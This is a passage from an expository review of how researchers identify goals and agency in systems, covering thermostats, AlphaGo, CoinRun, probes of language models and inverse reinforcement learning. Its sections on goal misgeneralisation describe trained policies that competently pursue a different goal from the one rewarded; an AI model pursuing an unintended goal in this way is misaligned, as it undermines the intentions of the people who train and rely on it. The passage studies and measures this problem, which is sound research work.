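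Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is one. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo would presumably play as before until someone retrained or reprogrammed it. On this definition, AlphaGo is not an agent but AlphaGo together with its training is, and its hundred defeats don't affect either conclusion.

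### Adapting badly

The definition requires a system to adapt, but allows it to adapt badly. However, the proof that the method finds the right graph assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change. We can test the method without this assumption on two mice that don't respond optimally.

One mouse always makes the wrong choice, going left, right, right and left in the four rows of the table. It gets the cheese only 30% of the time, but its policy responds to both the ice and the cheese. If it also stops responding when its choice no longer matters, the method counts it as an agent that cares about cheese. The graph doesn't show whether the mouse wants more cheese or less, so a mouse that avoids cheese and one with a reversed sense of direction would have the same graph.

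The other mouse learns where the cheese usually is but never learns about the ice. It chooses right, right, left and left, and gets the cheese half the time on average. It plausibly wants the cheese and wrongly believes that its feet will take it there. But a mouse that never notices the ice might also not notice when we start carrying it to a random square. It would then fail the third step, because it would keep choosing the side with the cheese even though its choice had no effect. So the method can count a mouse that adapts in the wrong direction as an agent, but not one that keeps trying when its efforts make no difference.

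### The coin at the end of the level

Changing the situation can also reveal that a successful system was pursuing something other than the goal it achieved. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The program trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in random places, and it generally ran past the coin and continued skilfully to the end.

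This is called goal misgeneralisation. The program kept its abilities in the new situation but seemed to use them for a different goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, a program gets stuck or runs into an enemy. Both can lead to a low return, so the return alone doesn't show which has occurred.

The return can also make the program seem to pursue the coin more than it does. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained program got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Coins often lie on the way to the end of the level, and the small difference could just reflect the trained program's skill at staying alive.

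Langosco and colleagues found that the program became much more likely to go for the coin when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralisation formally using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. Under their definition, a policy misgeneralises if its return in the new environment is low but a goal still predicts its behaviour better than a direct rule does. They tested this definition on scripted routes through a grid, not on the CoinRun program. Lower numbers in the middle columns of the table mean better predictions.

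| Scripted behaviour | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 6.74% |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The comparison therefore distinguishes heading to the wrong place from wandering aimlessly, even though both usually miss the goal. One weakness is that the definition doesn't specify what counts as a low return, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. The CoinRun program's 59% could therefore count as low or not.

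It is less clear that the program's goal is to reach the end of the level. It runs right whether or not the coin is there, much as a rat with a strong habit keeps pressing when it no longer wants the food. Abel and Ho describe a similar test in which an experimenter moves the water in a maze, and a rat that keeps going to the old place is acting from habit. Kenton and colleagues would also not count the program as an agent once its training had ended. The program can't be following a memorised sequence of moves, because it copes with new levels, but a general habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would cope with them too. By these tests, the program's goal isn't to get the coin. To find out whether its goal is to reach the end of the level, we would have to change something about the end, for instance by moving it to the left.

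### What trained systems pursue instead

When two goals would earn the same reward throughout training, the reward does not favour either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in such an ambiguous environment may produce a system that competently pursues the wrong goal in other environments. What the system learns depends on which features it can pick up more easily.

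Langosco and colleagues showed this by training a program to find a yellow line in a maze and then offering it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of the runs they counted. The program hadn't exactly failed, because nothing in its training had determined whether the colour or the shape mattered.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices. They trained 108 programs to find objects of a particular shape and colour in small mazes. Most were trained in two stages, each with its own target. Brown and Young then put each program in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

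They used three-quarters of the pairs to give every object a score for each program, then used the scores to predict which object the program would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct 89.73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The programs' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, so a program that reached its latest target every time could still be partly directed towards an older one.

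Other researchers have tried to prevent misgeneralisation by changing what training optimises. Ordinary training maximises the average return, so a few levels in which the coin is somewhere unusual have little effect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead proposes minimising the furthest a policy falls short of the best possible return in any level. A policy that ignores the coin then scores very badly if doing so loses the reward in even one kind of level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the worst shortfall. In simulated grids, existing training methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training, although they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst shortfall.

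### Looking inside

We might not need to change a system's situation if we could read its goal directly from its internal structure, which is possible for some simple systems. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy that is a decision tree, a series of questions that a person can read. The policy consistently avoided lava and reached a goal that was always in the same corner of a grid, but the tree showed that it had not learnt to look for the goal. After training with the goal and the lava in varying places, it could solve the general task.

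Neural networks are harder to interpret, and different parts of the same network can suggest different goals. The CoinRun program has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from the game and found that its estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. The estimate was highest when the character was just to the left of the final wall. But when they made the wall permeable, the character ran straight through it all 114 times it reached it. Anyone who had examined only the critic would have concluded that the program was trying to reach the wall.

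Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness inside a language model. They reasoned that a policy is more likely to be far-sighted if it gets rewards in only a few situations, because it has to plan for them. They trained versions of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. One version learnt from its errors on every token of an answer, while others learnt from their errors on only one or ten tokens. They then trained a classifier to tell the versions apart by their internal activity.

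The classifier also worked on models trained on a different set of mathematics problems. It rated the models trained on one token as most likely to have had sparse training, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on every token. Its accuracy was above 70% for the models trained on every token. This is good evidence that the type of training leaves a recognisable trace.

The classifier's result is much weaker evidence about goals. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the method assumes sparsity corresponds to goal-directedness, and that assumption seems doubtful in this experiment. If the tokens are chosen at random, as the paper describes, the expected error on one token equals the average error over all of them. Both kinds of training therefore push the model towards the same answers, but training on one token is noisier, and the classifier may have detected that noise.

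Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, in a grid. They first rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal, and found no significant difference in how well the model did. Unlike the CoinRun program, the model evidently responded to where the goal was.

They then tried to read the model's plans from its internal activity. A probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model reasoned about the problem, and 66.5% using activity from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The best result for predicting all of the next five moves was 7.3%, using activity from before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore seems to have at least a rough plan, which would be hard to establish from a single move. A plan like this could help to distinguish a system that is trying and failing from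 one that is wandering.

However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses its internal map to choose moves, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. If the model uses the map, this should change its moves. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. Replacing everything the model has worked out from the grid is almost the same as showing it a different grid, so this result doesn't show that the model uses the map that the probe found.

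## Why allowing failure makes goals harder to identify

A measure that tolerates failure still needs some way to rule goals out. If missing a goal never counts against having it, any behaviour is consistent with any goal. A stone in the grid might have the goal of reaching the cheese and be extremely bad at it. AlphaGo might have been trying to lose to Lee Sedol, even though it won four of their five games.

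### Planners and decompositions

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that more data doesn't solve this problem. The paper assumes that an observer already knows an agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The observer then tries to split the policy into what the agent wants and how it acts on what it wants.

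A planner p is a process, rational or not, that turns a reward function R into a policy p(R). A decomposition of a policy π is a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. The central theorem is that for every policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, so that p(R) = π for any R we choose. For the stone, π is to stay put, R rewards cheese, and p returns that same policy whatever the reward function.

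A rational agent's goal can also be ambiguous to an observer, but watching the agent in enough environments will distinguish any two goals that really differ. When the planner is unknown, more environments may not help, because every goal can still be paired with some planner that would produce the new behaviour.

This could be a serious problem for anyone trying to help the agent. Whatever policy the helper follows, under some reward function the loss is at least half that of the worst possible mistake. In the grid, someone who has to carry the mouse to one side without knowing whether it likes cheese can do no better than toss a coin. With rewards of +1 and −1, the mouse gets 2 less on the wrong side than on the right one, and a coin toss gives it 1 less on average.

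### Three decompositions that fit any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three decompositions that always work, for any policy that takes a definite action in each state.

The *indifferent planner* returns π for every reward function, and we pair it with a reward function that is 0 everywhere. On this account, AlphaGo makes its moves without having any goal.

The *greedy planner* takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. We pair it with a reward function R_π that gives 1 for the action π would take and 0 for any other. Under this pairing, AlphaGo's only goal is to make the moves it does make, so it performed perfectly in all hundred games it lost to AlphaGo Zero.

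The anti-greedy planner is the negative of the greedy planner. The negative of a planner p, written −p, does with a reward R what p would do with −R, so the anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. We pair it with −R_π, which gives −1 for the action π would take. The two minus signs cancel, and the result is π again. If we describe AlphaGo this way, every move it makes has negative reward, and it always picks the move with the lowest reward.

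These accounts of AlphaGo are absurd, but two of them are reasonable in the one-move grid. For example, a mouse might always step away from the cheese. Under the greedy decomposition, the mouse earns a point for stepping away, so it is avoiding the cheese and doing it well. Under the anti-greedy decomposition, it loses a point for stepping away, so it would do better to get the cheese and is always choosing wrongly.

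### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Preferring the simplest decomposition does little to rule out the three above, because all three are close to the minimum complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, as Legg and Hutter do for environments. Suppose the shortest program for AlphaGo's policy is a million bits long. No decomposition can be much shorter, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. The three decompositions need little more than the policy itself and a short instruction such as "take the action this program outputs", so they are only slightly longer than a million bits.

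This result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the decomposition we consider correct and every other decomposition takes an enormous program. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but there is no limit on how large that amount can be. The result covers only languages in which a few operations are short, such as applying a planner to a reward function, or reversing both. If these operations add at most c bits, each of the three decompositions is within c bits of the simplest. Requiring these operations to be short is a mild condition, since in most languages a short loop can pick the best item from a list.

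However, an explanation that is close to the simplest can still have almost no weight. If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, a hundred extra bits all but eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also depends on a conjecture that the decomposition people would find reasonable is more complex than the artificial ones. They point out that the reasonable decomposition would have to specify the exact size of each human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

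These are good reasons to think that the reasonable decomposition is complex, but the policy is complex too. If people's behaviour comes from wants and a flawed way of acting on them, the shortest program for that behaviour might contain the same two parts. The artificial decompositions would then have to include that program and would be slightly longer. So the conjecture may be false, and a preference for simplicity might rule out the artificial decompositions.

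Simplicity is much less likely to rule out the reversed version of a reasonable decomposition. If (p, R) fits a policy, so does (−p, −R), which adds only two minus signs. "Likes cheese and picks the better option" is no simpler than "dislikes cheese and picks the worse one". Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the reversed version does nearly the same calculation.

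### The mouse that usually goes the wrong way

The mouse at 0.2 can be described in several ways that predict exactly the same moves.

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses | Probability of moving towards the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid the cheese | Takes the better action 80% of the time | 0.2 |
| To get the cheese | Takes the worse action 80% of the time | 0.2 |
| Nothing | Steps away 80% of the time, whatever it wants | 0.2 |
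| To get the cheese | Steps away 80% of the time, whatever it wants | 0.2 |

Because the predictions are identical, no number of trials can favour one row over another, and the answer depends entirely on what we believed beforehand. Suppose we think that 90% of mice want cheese and the rest avoid it, and that, whatever they want, 90% usually choose the better action and the rest usually choose the worse one. The chance that a mouse avoids cheese and chooses well is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance that it wants cheese and chooses badly is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If these are the only two candidates, the odds between them stay even however many trials we run.

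Rajcic and Søgaard also raise the possibility of bluffing. In their example, a mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing.

### What each constraint rules out

Researchers have several ways to narrow the possibilities. The table applies them to three explanations: that the stone wants cheese, that AlphaGo wants only to make the moves it makes, and that the mouse at 0.2 wants cheese but chooses badly.

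| Constraint | Stone wants cheese | AlphaGo wants only its own moves | Mouse at 0.2 wants cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what goals can be about | Remains | Ruled out | Remains |
| Penalise complex goals | Remains | Ruled out | Remains |
| Require the goal to beat a device description | Ruled out | Ruled out, if complex goals cost more | Remains |
| Change the situation | Ruled out | Remains, if the goal covers the new situation | Depends on what the change does to its wants |
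| Look inside | Depends on how we read the internal parts | Depends on how we read the internal parts | Depends on how we read the internal parts |
| Assume some minimum of rationality | Remains | Remains | Ruled out, if the minimum is high enough |

MacDermott and colleagues use the first constraint. They measure goal-directedness towards a chosen set of variables that excludes the system's own actions, and they mention a penalty for complex goals as an alternative. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three goals to consider: getting it, not getting it, and indifference. That is far fewer than infinitely many, but the mouse at 0.2 scores the same for the first two. A penalty on goals alone also does not count against the indifferent planner, because indifference is the simplest possible goal and all the complexity is in the planner.

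The comparison with a device rules out the stone as an agent, because "It stays put" predicts everything the stone does, and adding a desire for cheese doesn't improve the prediction. Requiring a minimum of rationality doesn't rule out the stone, because a stone that can't move is doing as well as it can and so makes no mistakes. AlphaGo is also perfectly rational if all it wants is to make the moves it makes.

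Changing the situation seems more promising for the mouse at 0.2, but it still requires a small assumption of competence. If the mouse starts going towards cheese after cheese has made it ill, that suggests a reversed sense of direction. The new behaviour also fits the reversed decomposition, in which the mouse used to avoid cheese competently and the illness gave it a taste for cheese. Offering the mouse some cheese would rule out this second explanation only if a mouse with cheese in front of its nose eats it when it wants it.

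The last resort is to look inside the agent, which Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a game of poker. Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing as if his is stronger. She calls. She may want his money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and be judging by his confidence. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read her thoughts as a program, we would see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

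This would settle the matter if we knew which parts of the program represented the cards and Bob's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard add that different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained classifiers to predict from a network's weights which task it had learnt. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a harsh test, since anyone could have identified the task by running the network on a few examples. Their more troubling point is that a mouse could search for cheese while representing only "something yellow", so the goal might not be fully inside the mouse.

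### How much competence to assume

An observer has to assume an agent is competent to tell its goal from the opposite goal. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much depends on this assumption in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who mistakes the kind of error involved might conclude that the student enjoys working through the night.

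They simulated demonstrators with various faults, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, in 14-by-14 grids, and trained a neural network to infer both the planner and the rewards. In one version, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, which built in the assumption that demonstrators are roughly competent. In another, they skipped this step. They then tested the inferred rewards by planning optimally for them and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plans earned.

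| | Starting from an optimal planner | No such start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum reward, averaged over all demonstrators | 86.4% | 2.6% |
| Accuracy in predicting an optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids | 63.6% | 72.4% |

Without assuming competence, the network predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves better but learnt almost nothing useful about what the demonstrators wanted. This is a problem for identifying goals by predictive success alone.

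The researchers also tried giving the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, which raised the share of the maximum reward to 89.5%. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends this approach to arbitrarily poor behaviour, but it needs a dataset of behaviour with known rewards, so somebody must already have identified those goals in another way.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the assumption of competence by setting a limit, ε, on how far each demonstrator's return can fall below the best possible return. It then keeps every reward function under which the demonstrator stays within that limit.

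We can apply a simplified version to the mouse that gets the cheese with probability 0.2. The mouse receives x for getting the cheese and 1 − x for missing it, where x is between 0 and 1. A mouse with x = 1 wants only the cheese, one with x = 0 wants only to avoid it, and one with x = 0.5 doesn't care. If x = 1, the mouse earns 0.2 on average when it could have earned 1, a shortfall of 0.8. If x = 0, it earns 0.8 on average, a shortfall of 0.2.

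| Largest shortfall allowed (ε) | Values of x that fit the mouse at 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only |
| 0.1 | 0.25 to 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 1 |

The mouse must be indifferent if we allow no failure, but it could want anything if we allow a shortfall of 0.8. Between these limits, we can rule out a strong desire for cheese but not a mild one, because a mouse that barely cares loses little by choosing badly. Indifference fits the mouse's behavior whatever limit we choose, so this method can't show that the mouse has a goal. Kim and colleagues note the same difficulty with constant rewards and add further conditions to deal with it.

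They also prove that adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible reward functions. If the demonstrators vary enough, the set can come close to the rewards that make the ideal policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. But the limits have to be right. If we set ε at 0.2 for a mouse that wants only cheese and has a reversed sense of direction, we exclude its true reward function.

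Knowing how an agent fails can even make its goal easier to identify. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism and short-sightedness, in small random environments. For seven of the eight kinds, at least one setting made the agent's rewards easier to infer than a perfectly rational agent's. The exception was the kind that distorted the sizes of gains and losses.

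In the grid, a perfectly rational mouse always goes to the cheese, whether it likes cheese a little or a lot. A soft-optimal mouse with a known rationality parameter of 0.69 goes there 80% of the time if the rewards are +1 and −1, but 94% of the time if they are +2 and −2, so an observer can infer how much it likes cheese from how often it goes elsewhere. However, Chan and colleagues also found that treating a systematically irrational agent as merely noisy can be worse than making no inference.

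### Whether this concedes the point

Someone who thinks that agency requires success might say that a minimum of competence is itself a success requirement. This is partly true, because if a system's choices would never favour a goal under any circumstances, its behaviour gives us no reason to attribute that goal to it. Shimi similarly accepted that a player can be too bad at Go to count as trying to win.

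But a competence requirement can be much weaker than a requirement to succeed. When the cheese is in a locked box, no policy can get it, so the mouse's shortfall is 0 however often it fails. The cat at the empty mousehole passes for the same reason. Constant failure at an achievable goal is harder to allow. Ehring's bird, which always wounds its prey and never kills it, falls far short of the best possible hunter. It passes only if we compare it with what a bird of its abilities could do. AlphaGo has a similar problem against AlphaGo Zero, since a perfect player might have won many of those games. AlphaGo's competence shows in games against weaker opponents and in the quality of its moves.

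So the requirement concerns how a system's choices relate to a goal across a range of situations, and the system can meet it without reaching the goal. Observers can also get evidence of competence from elsewhere. The planners that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used to interpret failed plans search roughly in the direction of their goals, so an observer could still infer from a wasted key that the agent wanted the blue gem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must make similar assumptions about one another, because they often agree about what somebody wants and behaviour alone can't explain that agreement. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal and a reasonable way to pursue it.

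### How finely to describe a goal

Even if we settle how competent the mouse is, we still have to say exactly what it wants. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether its goal is this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later, and whether it really wants to stop being hungry. More generally, they ask how one could distinguish a goal with n conditions from a goal with the same n conditions and one more. There will always be a further condition that nobody has tested.

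Goals are even harder to identify when the agent fails. If a mouse gets the cheese, we can learn something about its goal from whether it eats the cheese, hides it or ignores it. We lose that evidence if the mouse never gets there. If it reaches neither a piece of cheddar nor a piece of mozzarella, we might still learn which it prefers by watching which way it turns, but not whether it would have stopped after one bite.

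Many of these questions have testable answers. If we replace the cheddar with mozzarella and the mouse loses interest, it didn't want just any cheese. Not every difference matters, either. Someone protecting a larder needs to know whether mice go for cheese, but not whether they want it for its protein. Rajcic and Søgaard nevertheless conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. They are open to using such scores as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings.

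### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this conclusion from goals to agency as a whole in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They divide Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's account of agency into four conditions: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame.

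We can draw the boundary of a system in different places. In the physicist Niels Bohr's example, a person holds a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model. Whether it adapts depends on what we count as adapting. A policy that always takes the same action in the same situation adapts if any change in output counts, since it does different things in different situations, but not if the policy itself has to change.

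They give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees. We could say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20 degrees. We could also say that a rock's goal is to roll down a hill, or to convince everyone that it is a rock. We need a principle that separates meaningful goals from the rest to dismiss these as meaningless, and they think the choice of principle is arbitrary.

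Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work. The argument makes a good case that we have to choose a frame, but "arbitrary" is too strong a word for that choice. They suggest that we might choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains behaviour, which would rule out the claim that the rock wants to convince us. The experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that prediction can't be the only test, because the version that better predicted the optimal demonstrator inferred far worse rewards. We would also have to ask whether the goal makes sense of the system's choices, which brings back the assumption of competence.

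A measure can also be informative even if it depends on choices made by the person using it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to several explicit choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look for the effects of its actions. It compares systems only when these choices match. Once someone has fixed the choices, the results are no longer a matter of opinion.

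The same is true of MEG. Two laboratories studying the mouse that always follows its unreliable sense of smell could report 0.19 and 0.69, because one used the cheese's location as the input and the other used the smell. Both values would be correct, and they would seem to conflict only if the laboratories didn't state which input they had used.
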